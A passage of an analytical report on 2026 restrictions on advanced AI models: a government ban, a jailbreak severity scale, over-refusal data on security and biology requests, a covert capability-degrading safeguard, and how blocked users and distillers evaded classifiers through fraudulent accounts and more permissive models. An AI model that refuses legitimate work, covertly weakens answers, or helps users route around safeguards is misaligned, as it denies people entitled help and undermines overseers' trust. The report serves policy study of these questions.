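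Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. But the law firm Spencer Fane points out that he set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Anthropic had accepted in its statement of 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but the settlement did not create the transparent legal process, based on technical facts, that the company wanted for such decisions.

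### A scale for jailbreaks

The dispute had been hard to resolve partly because developers and officials had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak. Anthropic began drafting its severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Scores run from CJS-0 to CJS-4, according to SecurityBrief UK. The last column of this table estimates, from public descriptions, how Amazon's technique would do on the four criteria.

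| Criterion | Low score | High score | Amazon's technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts | Low, if Anthropic's comparison is right |
| Breadth | It works for a narrow task | It works for many kinds of attack | Low |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second attempt | Possibly high |
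| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is widely known or available online | Possibly high, since defenders ask similar questions |

Anthropic intends to match its response to the score. For the most severe class of jailbreak, such as one that attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, it would begin deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirmed the severity.

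The scale would not have settled the June argument, though it might have made it more precise. The two sides disagreed mainly about capability gain, and someone they both trust would have to measure that. The criteria also rate what a jailbreak has already unlocked, whereas officials may have been more concerned about what attackers could unlock with further work.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI announced a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), the company showed the government its plans and the model's abilities before the launch, released Sol only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told the government who they were. An Associated Press report carried by AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), describes about 20 customers, all approved by the administration.

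No known jailbreak preceded this restriction, and OpenAI had rated Sol below its own Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some components of an attack but did not build a complete, working attack by itself. OpenAI complied but objected to making this kind of process the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from defenders and other users.

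CAISI evaluated the model while OpenAI's technical staff went to Washington to answer questions. The administration then approved a general release, which began on 9 July, as Quartz (2026) reports. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) also attributes the staggered release to the government's request. The public could use each model as follows:

| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
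|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Everyone | Vetted partners | Not released |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers | Not released |
| 26 June | No customers | Over 100 approved US organisations | About 20 partners |
| 1 July | Everyone | Approved US organisations | About 20 partners |
| 9 July | Everyone | Approved US organisations | Everyone |

OpenAI's customers suffered less disruption because they had not yet built anything on Sol. Delaying a launch by 13 days is much less harmful than withdrawing a product from people who already depend on it. That is a good reason for governments to test models before release, provided the testers have a deadline.

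The executive order's process is hard to call voluntary. OpenAI took part without a legal order, but it did so two weeks after the government had shown what it could do to a company that resisted. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process.

### Competing explanations

Sol's case also suggests that officials were worried about the capability of Anthropic's models as well as about the company. Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on one hacking benchmark, and the government asked OpenAI to restrict it too. An official told Axios in June that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration. Some observers, however, saw the ban as punishment. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused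 to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance.

Officials may also have distrusted Anthropic's vetting. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations for Mythos, many of them abroad, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan cite Washington Post reporting that one was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China, and that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched. If so, Amazon's report may have affected the timing of the ban more than the decision to impose one.

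A single episode cannot separate these causes. It also cannot show whether the ban prevented any attacks, because nobody knows how many attackers would have used the two models during those 18 days or what they used instead. Even if attacks had fallen, that would not show what barring only foreigners would achieve, because the shutdown cut off Americans too.

Outsiders may find the next case just as hard to judge. In August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework on time but did not publish it, according to The Next Web. The tests and the threshold remain classified, so the public cannot check whether Fable 5 would have crossed the threshold.

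## What does broad blocking cost legitimate users?

The June ban took Fable 5 away from everyone for 18 days. Anthropic's own filters affected fewer people, mainly biologists, security workers and people who build AI systems, but for much longer. When a filter blocks an honest request, the user loses time and may get a worse answer than the blocked model would have given. Most published complaints don't measure how much worse the answer was.

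### Biologists and clinicians

Silicon Canals, a technology news site, reports that when testers at The Verge and Business Insider asked Fable 5 what mitochondria are, its biology filter sent the question to Opus 4.8. The filter did the same with questions about mRNA vaccines, prions and the basic mechanisms of cancer. These blocks were absurd, but they barely inconvenienced the testers, because Opus 4.8 can explain mitochondria well.

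A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, reported that the filter fired on essentially the first turn of new Claude Code sessions. This may be because the filters check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier chats, according to an Anthropic help page. Someone fixing a chart in a malaria simulation could therefore trigger a block without asking anything about biology. This is one person's account, but it describes lost working time, which is more serious than a silly answer to a test question.

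The August update ended most blocks on everyday medical questions. But Anthropic said Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology or drug development, because it kept blocking requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Later that month, Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, but these did not remove the remaining blocks.

Anthropic's own tests give a rough measure of what these researchers lost. Fable and Mythos are the same model, so Mythos's score shows what Fable could do without the block, and the fallback model's score shows what blocked users got. The fallback for biology was Opus 4.8 at launch and Opus 5 by August. The table shows Mythos's lead over the fallback in percentage points, calculated from the system cards Anthropic published in June and September. A minus sign means the fallback did better.

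| Task | Mythos 5 over Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 over Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 over Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data puzzles that human experts solved | 3.5 | −1.3 | −1.1 |
| Data puzzles that human experts could not solve | 6.1 | −7.1 | −7.7 |
| Analysing gene activity across a slice of tissue | 2.6 | −3.3 | 5.1 |
| Analysing gene activity in single cells | 1.1 | −1.3 | 1.3 |
| Predicting how mutations affect a protein | 5.2 | −1.9 | 1.6 |
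| Designing new protein sequences | Not reported | −2.0 | 3.6 |
| Choosing which protein designs to test | Not reported | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Organic chemistry (harder questions from September) | 3.9 | −1.4 | 3.5 |
| Finding and fixing errors in laboratory protocols | 7.1 | 5.5 | 9.1 |
| Extending a published protocol | Not reported | −10.3 | −2.8 |

At launch, blocked biologists were sent to a model that scored a few points lower than Fable 5 on every task. Once Opus 5 became the fallback, they were sent to a model that scored higher than Fable 5 on eight of the ten tasks. Gaps of a point or two could be noise, but the middle column shows no sign that most researchers were losing much. In August, Anthropic still described Opus 5 as less capable than Fable 5 in biology. That description and these results could both be true, because these tests cover beneficial research and Anthropic tests for weapons-related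 abilities separately.

The exception is fixing faulty protocols, where the blocked model led in all three comparisons. By September, a laboratory with 100 such problems could expect to solve about 70 with the blocked Mythos 5.1 and 61 with Opus 5. If each extra failure wasted a week of bench work, the laboratory would lose nine weeks to the block. But OpenAI considers troubleshooting the main obstacle for a novice trying to make a pathogen, so the block denies honest users the same help it is meant to keep from attackers.

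Drug designers may have lost more than these scores suggest. In laboratory tests commissioned by Anthropic, nearly half of the proteins Mythos 5.1 designed for 12 targets bound to their targets, compared with a typical 10–15% in the field. Anthropic did not report a comparable figure for Opus 5, so it is unknown how much designers lose by falling back to that model. A computer-based test from November showed a smaller gap, with Anthropic scoring Mythos 5.2 at 85.1% on designing binding proteins and Opus 5.5, without safeguards, at 82.6%.

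The loss to clinicians was probably small by September. Fable 5.1, with its safeguards on, scored 74.2% on 525 conversations that doctors had written about clinical work, and Opus 5 scored 73.4%, so a doctor whose question went to Opus 5 would rarely have noticed a worse answer.

These comparisons all assume a fallback. Anthropic (2026) explains in the revised June system card that API requests get no fallback unless the developer sets one up. Without one, the model returns a refusal and a reason. A company that runs thousands of documents through Fable overnight would therefore get no answer for each blocked document, rather than a slightly worse one, until someone adds a fallback to the software.

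### Security defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of AI models refusing to help cyber defenders. It analysed 2,390 requests for help from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, so any refusal was a mistake.

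The models refused 291 of the requests, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 6.6%. Refusals were most common for some of the most urgent work:

| Task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Hardening a system (closing off ways to attack it) | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
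| Analysing logs | 0% |

The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" and "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. But those percentages imply that only about 120 requests contained such words, and that those requests account for fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals. A list of forbidden words would therefore explain few of the refusals. Campbell and colleagues predicted refusals much better from a numerical summary of each request's meaning, which suggests that the models were reacting to a general resemblance to attacks.

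The models refused students more often when the students explained that they had permission. Requests with phrases such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side) were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for those without. Students might have mentioned their role mainly when asking for something sensitive, so Campbell and colleagues removed the phrases and tried the same requests again. The refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Training may have made the models more likely to refuse requests with such claims because attackers make the same claims. This supports checking permission outside the conversation, as the verification programmes now do.

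These figures overstate the harm in one way, because Campbell and colleagues counted vague advice and suggestions to consult a professional as refusals, and a student under attack might still have got something useful from those answers. They set out to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score, which would have come close to measuring real loss, but their main results do not include that comparison.

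The models in the study date from 2024, when refusal rates already varied widely. *CyberSecEval 2* (2024), a set of security tests from Meta, used harmless prompts that sounded suspicious. Several models refused fewer than 15% of them, while CodeLlama-70B refused 70%. Neither study can give a rate for Fable 5, whose separate classifiers do most of the blocking. TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity vets protest ‘dangerous’ US government ban on Anthropic’s most powerful models* (2026) reports that many experts found Fable 5 stopped essentially any cybersecurity prompt. Fable 5 answered all 15 textbook security questions in the outside test described earlier, so that can't be literally true, but it may fairly describe how the model handles practical security work.

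A better measure of loss is how many tasks the same model completes with and without its safeguards. In September Anthropic made this comparison on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of general programming tasks. Mythos 5.1, without the safeguards, completed 60.9% of them. Fable 5.1, with the safeguards, completed 55.8%, with Opus models taking over whenever a filter intervened. The filters therefore reduced the number of completed tasks by about one in twelve. In November the equivalent gap on a set of scientific computing tasks was only 0.7 points (75.3% against 74.6%). Terminal-Bench is still an artificial test, but failed tasks are a more direct measure of loss than notices about switching models.

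The open letter against the June ban is weaker evidence. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that more than 100 security researchers objected that the ban was hampering legitimate defensive work. They knew the field well, and their objection to the government's reasoning was a good one. But if Fable 5 was already blocking most practical security requests, the ban took little security help away from its ordinary users. Opus 4.8 had been answering the requests that Fable 5 blocked, and the ban did not cover it. Before the ban, Anthropic had found that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, because in practice Opus was doing them.

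Project Glasswing's members lost much more, because they had been using Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards. According to Gidi Cohen, the head of the security company Bonfy.AI, a serious flaw found by the model takes about two weeks to patch on average, while Mythos Preview could turn a published flaw into a working exploit in under a day (quoted in Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic splits Claude Fable 5 amid cyber risk fears*). Two weeks without the model is therefore about as long as one round of patching. Nobody has reported a break-in that Mythos would have prevented during the ban, though such a case would be hard to identify.

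### AI researchers and the hidden safeguard

Fable 5 launched with another restriction on people developing advanced language models. It covered work such as designing AI chips and building the systems that train a model across thousands of chips. Anthropic worried about speeding up other companies that might build equally dangerous systems with weaker protections.

The other filters told users when a weaker model was answering. This one did not. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) drew attention to a passage in the original system card which stated that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would go on answering, but less well. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reprints Anthropic's list of methods:

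- Anthropic could alter the user's prompt before the model read it.
- It could use a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
- It could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes the model's behaviour by training a small number of parameters.

Anthropic estimated that its covert limits on Claude Fable 5 would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Researchers reacted angrily within hours (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball said the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, the head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would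 still use its best model for the same work it was blocking for others.

By the next day, Anthropic had apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8, with a notice. Anthropic also warned that users might see more false positives.

The main argument for hiding a block is that a notice tells attackers they have triggered the filter, so they can reword a request until the notice disappears. A developer that shows a notice therefore has to block a wider range of requests. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic hid the safeguard to affect as few people as possible, but still considers hiding it a serious mistake, because everyone who gets an odd answer about machine learning starts to wonder whether the safeguard weakened it.

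By his figures, the hidden safeguard would weaken the answers to about 30 of every 100,000 requests. A visible one might have to catch ten times as many, or 300, but those users would know their requests had been caught and would still get an answer from Opus. If the hidden safeguard made people doubt even 3% of answers, that would be 3,000 answers. The 3% is hypothetical, but any share above 0.3% would affect more requests than the visible safeguard does.

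When blocks are hidden, users also can't report false positives, so the developer gets less help correcting its filter, and outsiders can't check a figure such as 0.03%. A researcher may follow bad advice from the model, see the experiment fail and abandon a good idea. Users who see that they've been blocked can rephrase the request, use another model or complain.

A hidden block would also distort tests of the model. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that even the visible filters made testing harder, because Claude Code recorded the switch to Opus 4.8 in a log but did not mention it in the answer. Testers had to search the logs to find out which model they were scoring. With the hidden safeguard, the logs would have contained no switch to find. Anthropic's June system card also assesses the risk that a misaligned model could undermine research at other AI developers.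 If a developer deliberately weakens its model's help with such research, outsiders will find it harder to recognise a model that does so because it is misaligned.

The original safeguard was in place for only a few days, so the direct loss was probably small, though nobody has measured how much worse it made the answers. The damage to trust could last longer. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in this restriction, unlike in blocking virology, because the restricted users included its competitors. The safety concern may still be sincere, but this commercial interest is a good reason to want independent evidence about whom the filter catches. The visible version of the safeguard remains, and Anthropic now lists a narrow set of blocked tasks, including distributed training infrastructure, chip design and low-level code for certain unusual chips.

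### People outside the approved groups

Some users lost access because of where they were or whom they worked for. After the ban, Anthropic had to keep its international Glasswing partners waiting for Mythos 5, and on 1 September it launched Mythos 5.1 only for a set of US organisations. A foreign power company that Anthropic had already judged trustworthy could therefore have only the public models for weeks while a similar US company had Mythos. There are no published figures on how many flaws such companies left unrepaired as a result.

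There is just as little evidence of how much users depended on Fable 5. The worries of European politicians and the lawsuit over the June ban don't show how much work stopped or how easily people replaced the model. Losing access could severely hurt a company that had built a product on it but barely affect someone who used it to polish emails.

Institutional requirements exclude a different group, such as biologists who work at start-ups or alone. Only principal investigators, or the equivalent, at academic or nonprofit research institutions can register for the free science subscriptions. Anthropic lets any researcher apply for up to $50,000 in usage credits per project, but the credits reduce the price of using Claude without removing the biology block.

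Small open-source projects probably lost the most between June and September, before Fable 5.1 could search their code for flaws, because their volunteers can rarely get into the higher access tiers. No study seems to have counted the flaws these projects missed, so the size of the loss is unknown.

### Would waiting have been worse?

Anthropic defends the broad blocks by saying that the alternative was to delay the launch for everyone by weeks or months. In the revised system card, it says it prioritised the coverage and robustness of its classifiers "in order to launch Fable more quickly", and planned to make them more precise afterwards. Mowshowitz argues that users who complain about being sent back to Opus in 5% of sessions should compare that with having only Opus in all of them.

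The dates support this for the first two months. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June and released the better biology filter on 7 August, 59 days later. The ban was in force for about a third of that time, so the early launch gave the public roughly 40 extra days of use. Since biologists still had Opus 4.8, the block on mitochondria was a minor annoyance compared with the benefit of a better model for programmers, lawyers and translators.

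This defence depends on users knowing when they have been blocked. A biologist who sees a notice can choose another tool, but a researcher who unknowingly got weakened advice from Fable 5 could have ended up worse off than with Opus 4.8. An early launch was therefore a much weaker justification for the hidden safeguard than for the visible ones.

An early launch also can't justify the blocks that remained after August, when Anthropic kept professional virology and drug design blocked because of the risk of misuse, not because its filter was unfinished. Researchers in those fields needed vetted access, but scientists couldn't generally apply for it until up to five months after the launch. Working with the US government may have slowed this down, but the public launch didn't require such a long wait. Anthropic could have started checking laboratories' credentials while it was still testing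 the model, since those checks don't depend on a finished classifier.

Anthropic is also well placed to find out how much the wait for access slowed research. If it has more qualified applicants than it can admit at once, it could choose the first group by lottery and compare their work with that of the laboratories still using Opus. Counting repaired protocols, successful protein designs and weeks of bench work saved would provide much better evidence than benchmark scores or complaints about blocked questions on mitochondria.

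## Do blocked users and attackers find another way?

Most of the biologists whom Fable 5 blocked still got an answer, because Anthropic passed their requests to an Opus model. People whom a developer shuts out completely have to find their own alternative, and so do attackers. They have four options, which leave the developer with different amounts of information:

| Response | What the blocked person ends up with | What the developer can still see |
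|---|---|---|
| Giving up | Their own skills and ordinary tools | Nothing further |
| Evading the block | The restricted model, at the cost of money, effort and the risk of losing the account | Their requests, though perhaps under a false name |
| Switching to another provider | A model that may be weaker or less guarded | Nothing, unless the providers share information |
| Running an open-weight model | A model that is usually weaker, with filters they can remove | Nothing, and no other company sees the requests either |

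### Italy's ChatGPT ban

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on privacy grounds. Italians got it back about four weeks later. Programmers in neighbouring countries never lost it, so economists could estimate the effect of the ban by comparing the two groups:

effect = change in Italy − change in the comparison countries

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared about 1,800 Italian users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with about 6,400 users in Austria and France. It reported that, among Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation, output of releases (finished versions of software for other people to install) fell by around 50% in the first two business days after Italy banned ChatGPT, then recovered. On an average day 2.4% of these users published a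 release, and the ban reduced that by 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of their activity did not change significantly, and neither did the output of users who listed no organisation.

A year later, the economists replaced this paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which used data on more than 36,000 people, added Spain to the comparison and found no significant effect on output overall. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days of the ban, perhaps because ChatGPT had been giving them faulty code that they struggled to correct. *Beyond Code* (2025), a later study of the same ban, estimates that Italian programmers' productivity fell by 8.7% immediately afterwards.

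Because these estimates are so far apart, the ban is poor evidence of how much programmers lose without a model, but it is better evidence of how quickly people look for a way round a block. Virtual private networks (VPNs) can make a user appear to be in another country. Google's index of Italian searches about them, which runs from 0 to 100, rose by 52 points on the first working day of the ban, and the increase faded over the next three days. Use of a harder-to-block form of the anonymity network Tor was about 9% higher that week. Neither figure measures how many people got back to ChatGPT, and some who searched for a VPN may not have used one.

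Successful evasion also makes a ban look less harmful than it is for the people it stops. If some users keep their access and lose nothing, then

loss among those who were really cut off = average loss ÷ (1 − share who evaded the ban)

If a third of Italian programmers had evaded the ban and lost nothing, an average loss of 8.7% would mean the rest lost about 13%. Many programmers did not need to evade it, because GitHub's coding assistant and some rival chatbots were still available.

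### Scientists in countries without ChatGPT

OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in China, Russia or Iran. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) tested whether scientists there used it anyway. The researchers had no access to OpenAI's records, so they looked for ChatGPT's writing style. They had ChatGPT polish abstracts of scientific papers from before its launch, then trained a classifier to tell the two versions apart, partly from words such as "delve" that ChatGPT overused. They then ran the classifier on preprints, which are papers posted before journal review.

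By August 2023 the classifier attributed about 22% of abstracts from China to ChatGPT, compared with 11% from countries where it was legally available. China's first major domestic chatbot did not open to the general public until the end of that month.

The higher use where ChatGPT was unavailable may reflect greater demand rather than an effect of the restriction, since Chinese scientists who publish in English have more reason than Americans to want help with their writing. Bao and colleagues therefore also compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and use was still 2.2 percentage points higher where ChatGPT was unavailable. This comparison is fairer, but China and South Korea differ in other ways that could affect demand.

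The data from the first ten weeks are easier to interpret, because ChatGPT was then the only major public chatbot. In biology and medicine, scientists with and without legal access used it equally. In a second sample, mainly from computing, mathematics and physics, use was 2.1 points lower in the restricted countries. That difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 4.6 points lower to 0.5 points higher. The restriction may therefore have kept some people from using ChatGPT until a market in accounts and intermediaries developed.

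Both studies concern an entire chatbot that ordinary people wanted for everyday work and that providers restricted only by location. To open an early ChatGPT account, a user needed little more than a phone number and an internet address in a permitted country. OpenAI tightened its blocks on unsupported countries in July 2024. Developers now look for groups of fake accounts and, for the most dangerous abilities, also check who users are and what work they do, which is much harder to fake than a location. People also have less need to evade a block now, because they can download open-weight models far better than the ChatGPT of 2023.

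### Companies barred because of their owners

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but Chinese companies kept using it through subsidiaries in other countries. In September 2025 Anthropic responded with a rule based on ownership. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of a place where Anthropic does not sell, including any that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in such places. A Singapore company with a 60% Chinese parent therefore lost access even if all its staff worked in Singapore. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) describes this as the first such public move by a major US AI company and puts the revenue at stake in the hundreds of millions.

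A company barred by Anthropic's ownership rule can keep its access by lying about its owners until Anthropic finds out. Less than six months after introducing the rule, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic said they had exchanged more than 16 million requests and answers with Claude.

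By September 2026 Anthropic had detected further campaigns by seven Chinese developers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives minimum counts for the largest. The periods differ, so the last column converts them to a daily rate:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
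| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. The ownership rule did not keep out rich companies that were determined to use Claude. It may have kept out others, but reports on fraud don't cover companies that obeyed the rule and stopped using Claude.

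### What is documented and what is alleged

For *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that Chinese organisations were using the output of leading US models in increasingly sophisticated ways to train competitors. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, published by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found military researchers doing the same with output from OpenAI and Anthropic models. Training on another model's output, known as distillation, is not illegal, as Reuters points out, and developers elsewhere do it too. Anthropic objects to the use of false identities and to companies copying its models without permission.

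Anthropic's figures are harder to check because they come from its own records, which outsiders cannot inspect. It says it identified the developers from network addresses, request details that matched the public profiles of senior staff, and what other companies saw on their own systems. This account is specific enough to be credible, but Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

The US government went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and alleged that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Traffic records alone could not prove either allegation. Some details are also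 puzzling. For example, the agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 months after R1 came out, so it could have contributed only to later versions.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It described distillation as a neutral technique that US companies also use, including on Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. In Xinhua's report, the ministry does not claim that Chinese companies avoid distilling US models. The two governments seem to disagree mainly about how much distillation happens and whether it is wrong.

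The agencies advise US developers to subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected distillers, so that the answers are less useful for training. This has the same drawbacks as the hidden safeguard against AI researchers that Anthropic abandoned in June.

Reports of unauthorised access to Mythos are much weaker. A June commentary from CEPA, a think tank, mentions China "reportedly accessing Mythos" but gives no details of who got in, when or how. US officials' suspicions about a South Korean telecommunications company with access to the model are a separate allegation. Anthropic said in September that it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos and no malicious cyber activity on it. A breach is still possible, because someone quietly using a partner's account might do neither, but so far there is no public evidence of one.

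### What determined users did

Anthropic's September report also says that Zhipu tried to distil Fable 5's cybersecurity abilities before releasing its own GLM 5.3 model. Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, and Zhipu eventually gave up. Its employees then switched to Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Zhipu therefore still got help with cybersecurity, some of it from an Anthropic model.

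A persistent operator can get around a ban and also send refused requests to another model. In May, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for a project in which a military institute would alter the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not sell. Anthropic banned the accounts and notified other developers and the authorities. The operator was back within days, and later changed the platform so that a more permissive model received the requests Claude would refuse.

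Blocks did limit the help that another researcher got. This person worked on bird flu, also used Claude from an unsupported country, and exchanged thousands of messages with it over several weeks. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block such work, so the researcher used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are among the company's weakest models. Anthropic estimates that these models provided mainly clerical help. It does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm.

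The pattern in cybercrime is harder to interpret. The attackers in Anthropic's report used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the only misuse of Fable or Mythos it describes was one case of distillation. Safeguards may have kept attackers away from the strongest models, attackers may not have needed those models, or Anthropic may have failed to detect some misuse of Fable. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian intelligence, targeted more than 20 organisations and used the weaker models to automate most of its operations, including rebuilding its malware whenever security software detected it. Withholding Mythos does little to prevent attacks that Opus can already support.

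### How far behind are open-weight models?

Switching matters less if the alternatives are much worse. In *Cut Off*, a commentary written after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Leicht puts "fast followers" such as DeepSeek six to nine months behind the leading models. This is an informed estimate of general ability, not a measurement. Because DeepSeek and several of its Chinese competitors publish their weights, it also roughly indicates when people can download a model of a given ability. On that estimate, an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview would appear between October 2026 and January 2027.

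For cybersecurity, the nearest thing to an estimate is Anthropic's June forecast that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, that is, between December 2026 and June 2027. The forecast does not separate open-weight models from closed ones. The open-weight Kimi K2.7 could already find the flaws in Amazon's report on Fable 5, but so could models much weaker than Mythos, so this is little evidence of how far open-weight models trail the most capable ones.

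Distillation narrows the gap. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. The US agencies allege that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Fable 5, which went on sale in June.

Restricting one subject might preserve a longer lead in that subject, because a distiller cannot copy answers that the model refuses to give. Zhipu's failure with Fable supports this. But Anthropic's own experiments suggest that the protection is incomplete. Anthropic found that distilling a leading model can help a developer reach dangerous abilities in biology or cybersecurity even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject, because general reasoning carries over. The safeguards do not carry over, so a distilled copy with open weights could have much of the original's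 ability without its filters.

### What the head start achieved

If an open-weight model will match a restricted one in eight months, the restriction gives defenders at most eight months to prepare. Outside Project Glasswing, most cyber defenders got only a small part of that time. From 21 August, four and a half months after Mythos Preview was announced, Anthropic's enterprise customers could have it scan their code. Other defenders could not generally apply to use it directly until October. If Leicht's estimate is right, they had at most about three months before attackers could download something comparable.

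A short head start may still be valuable if the first organisations with access repair widely used software. Its value could be measured by how many serious flaws found by Mythos were fixed by developers and patched by users before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's August account of the programme does not include that number, though it mentions $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations and help with scanning and patching widely used projects. The 2,100 repairs that customers made with the early version of Claude Security don't count towards the total, because that version ran on the public Opus 4.8.

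Even a full count of the damage would not show how much the restriction prevented, because nobody can observe the damage that would have occurred without it. If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April, far more defenders would have been searching for flaws, but so would far more attackers.

The time gained by restricting a model is harder to use in biology, because people cannot install a patch against a virus. Leicht suggests making society more resilient and screening the manufacture of biological materials, so that less depends on restricting models. Governments and manufacturers would have to do most of that work, and a developer that withholds virology capabilities for nine months gains little if nobody else acts in the meantime.

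### Do blocks stop only the honest?

Critics of restrictions often argue that honest users obey them while criminals find a way round. Whether that is true depends on how attackers divide among the four responses. Suppose that a block affects 100 attackers. Fifty give up, 30 switch to another provider and keep 40% of the uplift, 15 use an open-weight model and keep 50%, and five evade the block and keep all of it. The uplift that remains is

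(30 × 0.4) + (15 × 0.5) + (5 × 1) = 24.5 out of 100

so the block removes about three-quarters of the uplift, although half of the attackers carried on. But the five who evade it are probably the most skilled and best funded. If each of them would do 20 times as much damage as any of the others, the block prevents only about 39% of the harm.

These shares are invented, and real ones would be very hard to measure because people who give up leave no trace. Investigators mostly find those who carried on, so reports of misuse make blocks look less effective than they are. The Italian and scientific studies don't solve this problem, because their subjects were mostly honest people who wanted a useful product and risked little by evading a block. A criminal who evades one risks more, because doing so gives a US company records that it can pass to the police.

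The critics are most convincing about rules based on nationality or ownership. Alibaba could afford thousands of accounts, while an honest subsidiary in Singapore had to stop using Claude. The critics are less convincing about narrow blocks on dangerous requests. Those blocks made Zhipu give up on Fable's cyber abilities and left the bird-flu researcher with much weaker help.

Blocks can also reveal people they fail to stop. Anthropic learned about the platform for life scientists because its classifier had blocked one grant application, and the investigation uncovered dozens of users. The operator returned within days, which limited the benefit, but Anthropic knew what to look for and has continued to ban the accounts it finds.

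This works only while attackers want a hosted model. The scientists on that platform took the trouble to reach Claude because it was better than what they could run themselves. As open-weight models catch up, more attackers will be able to run one on their own computers, where a developer can't see or block their requests.

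## Should the law target models, uses or developers?

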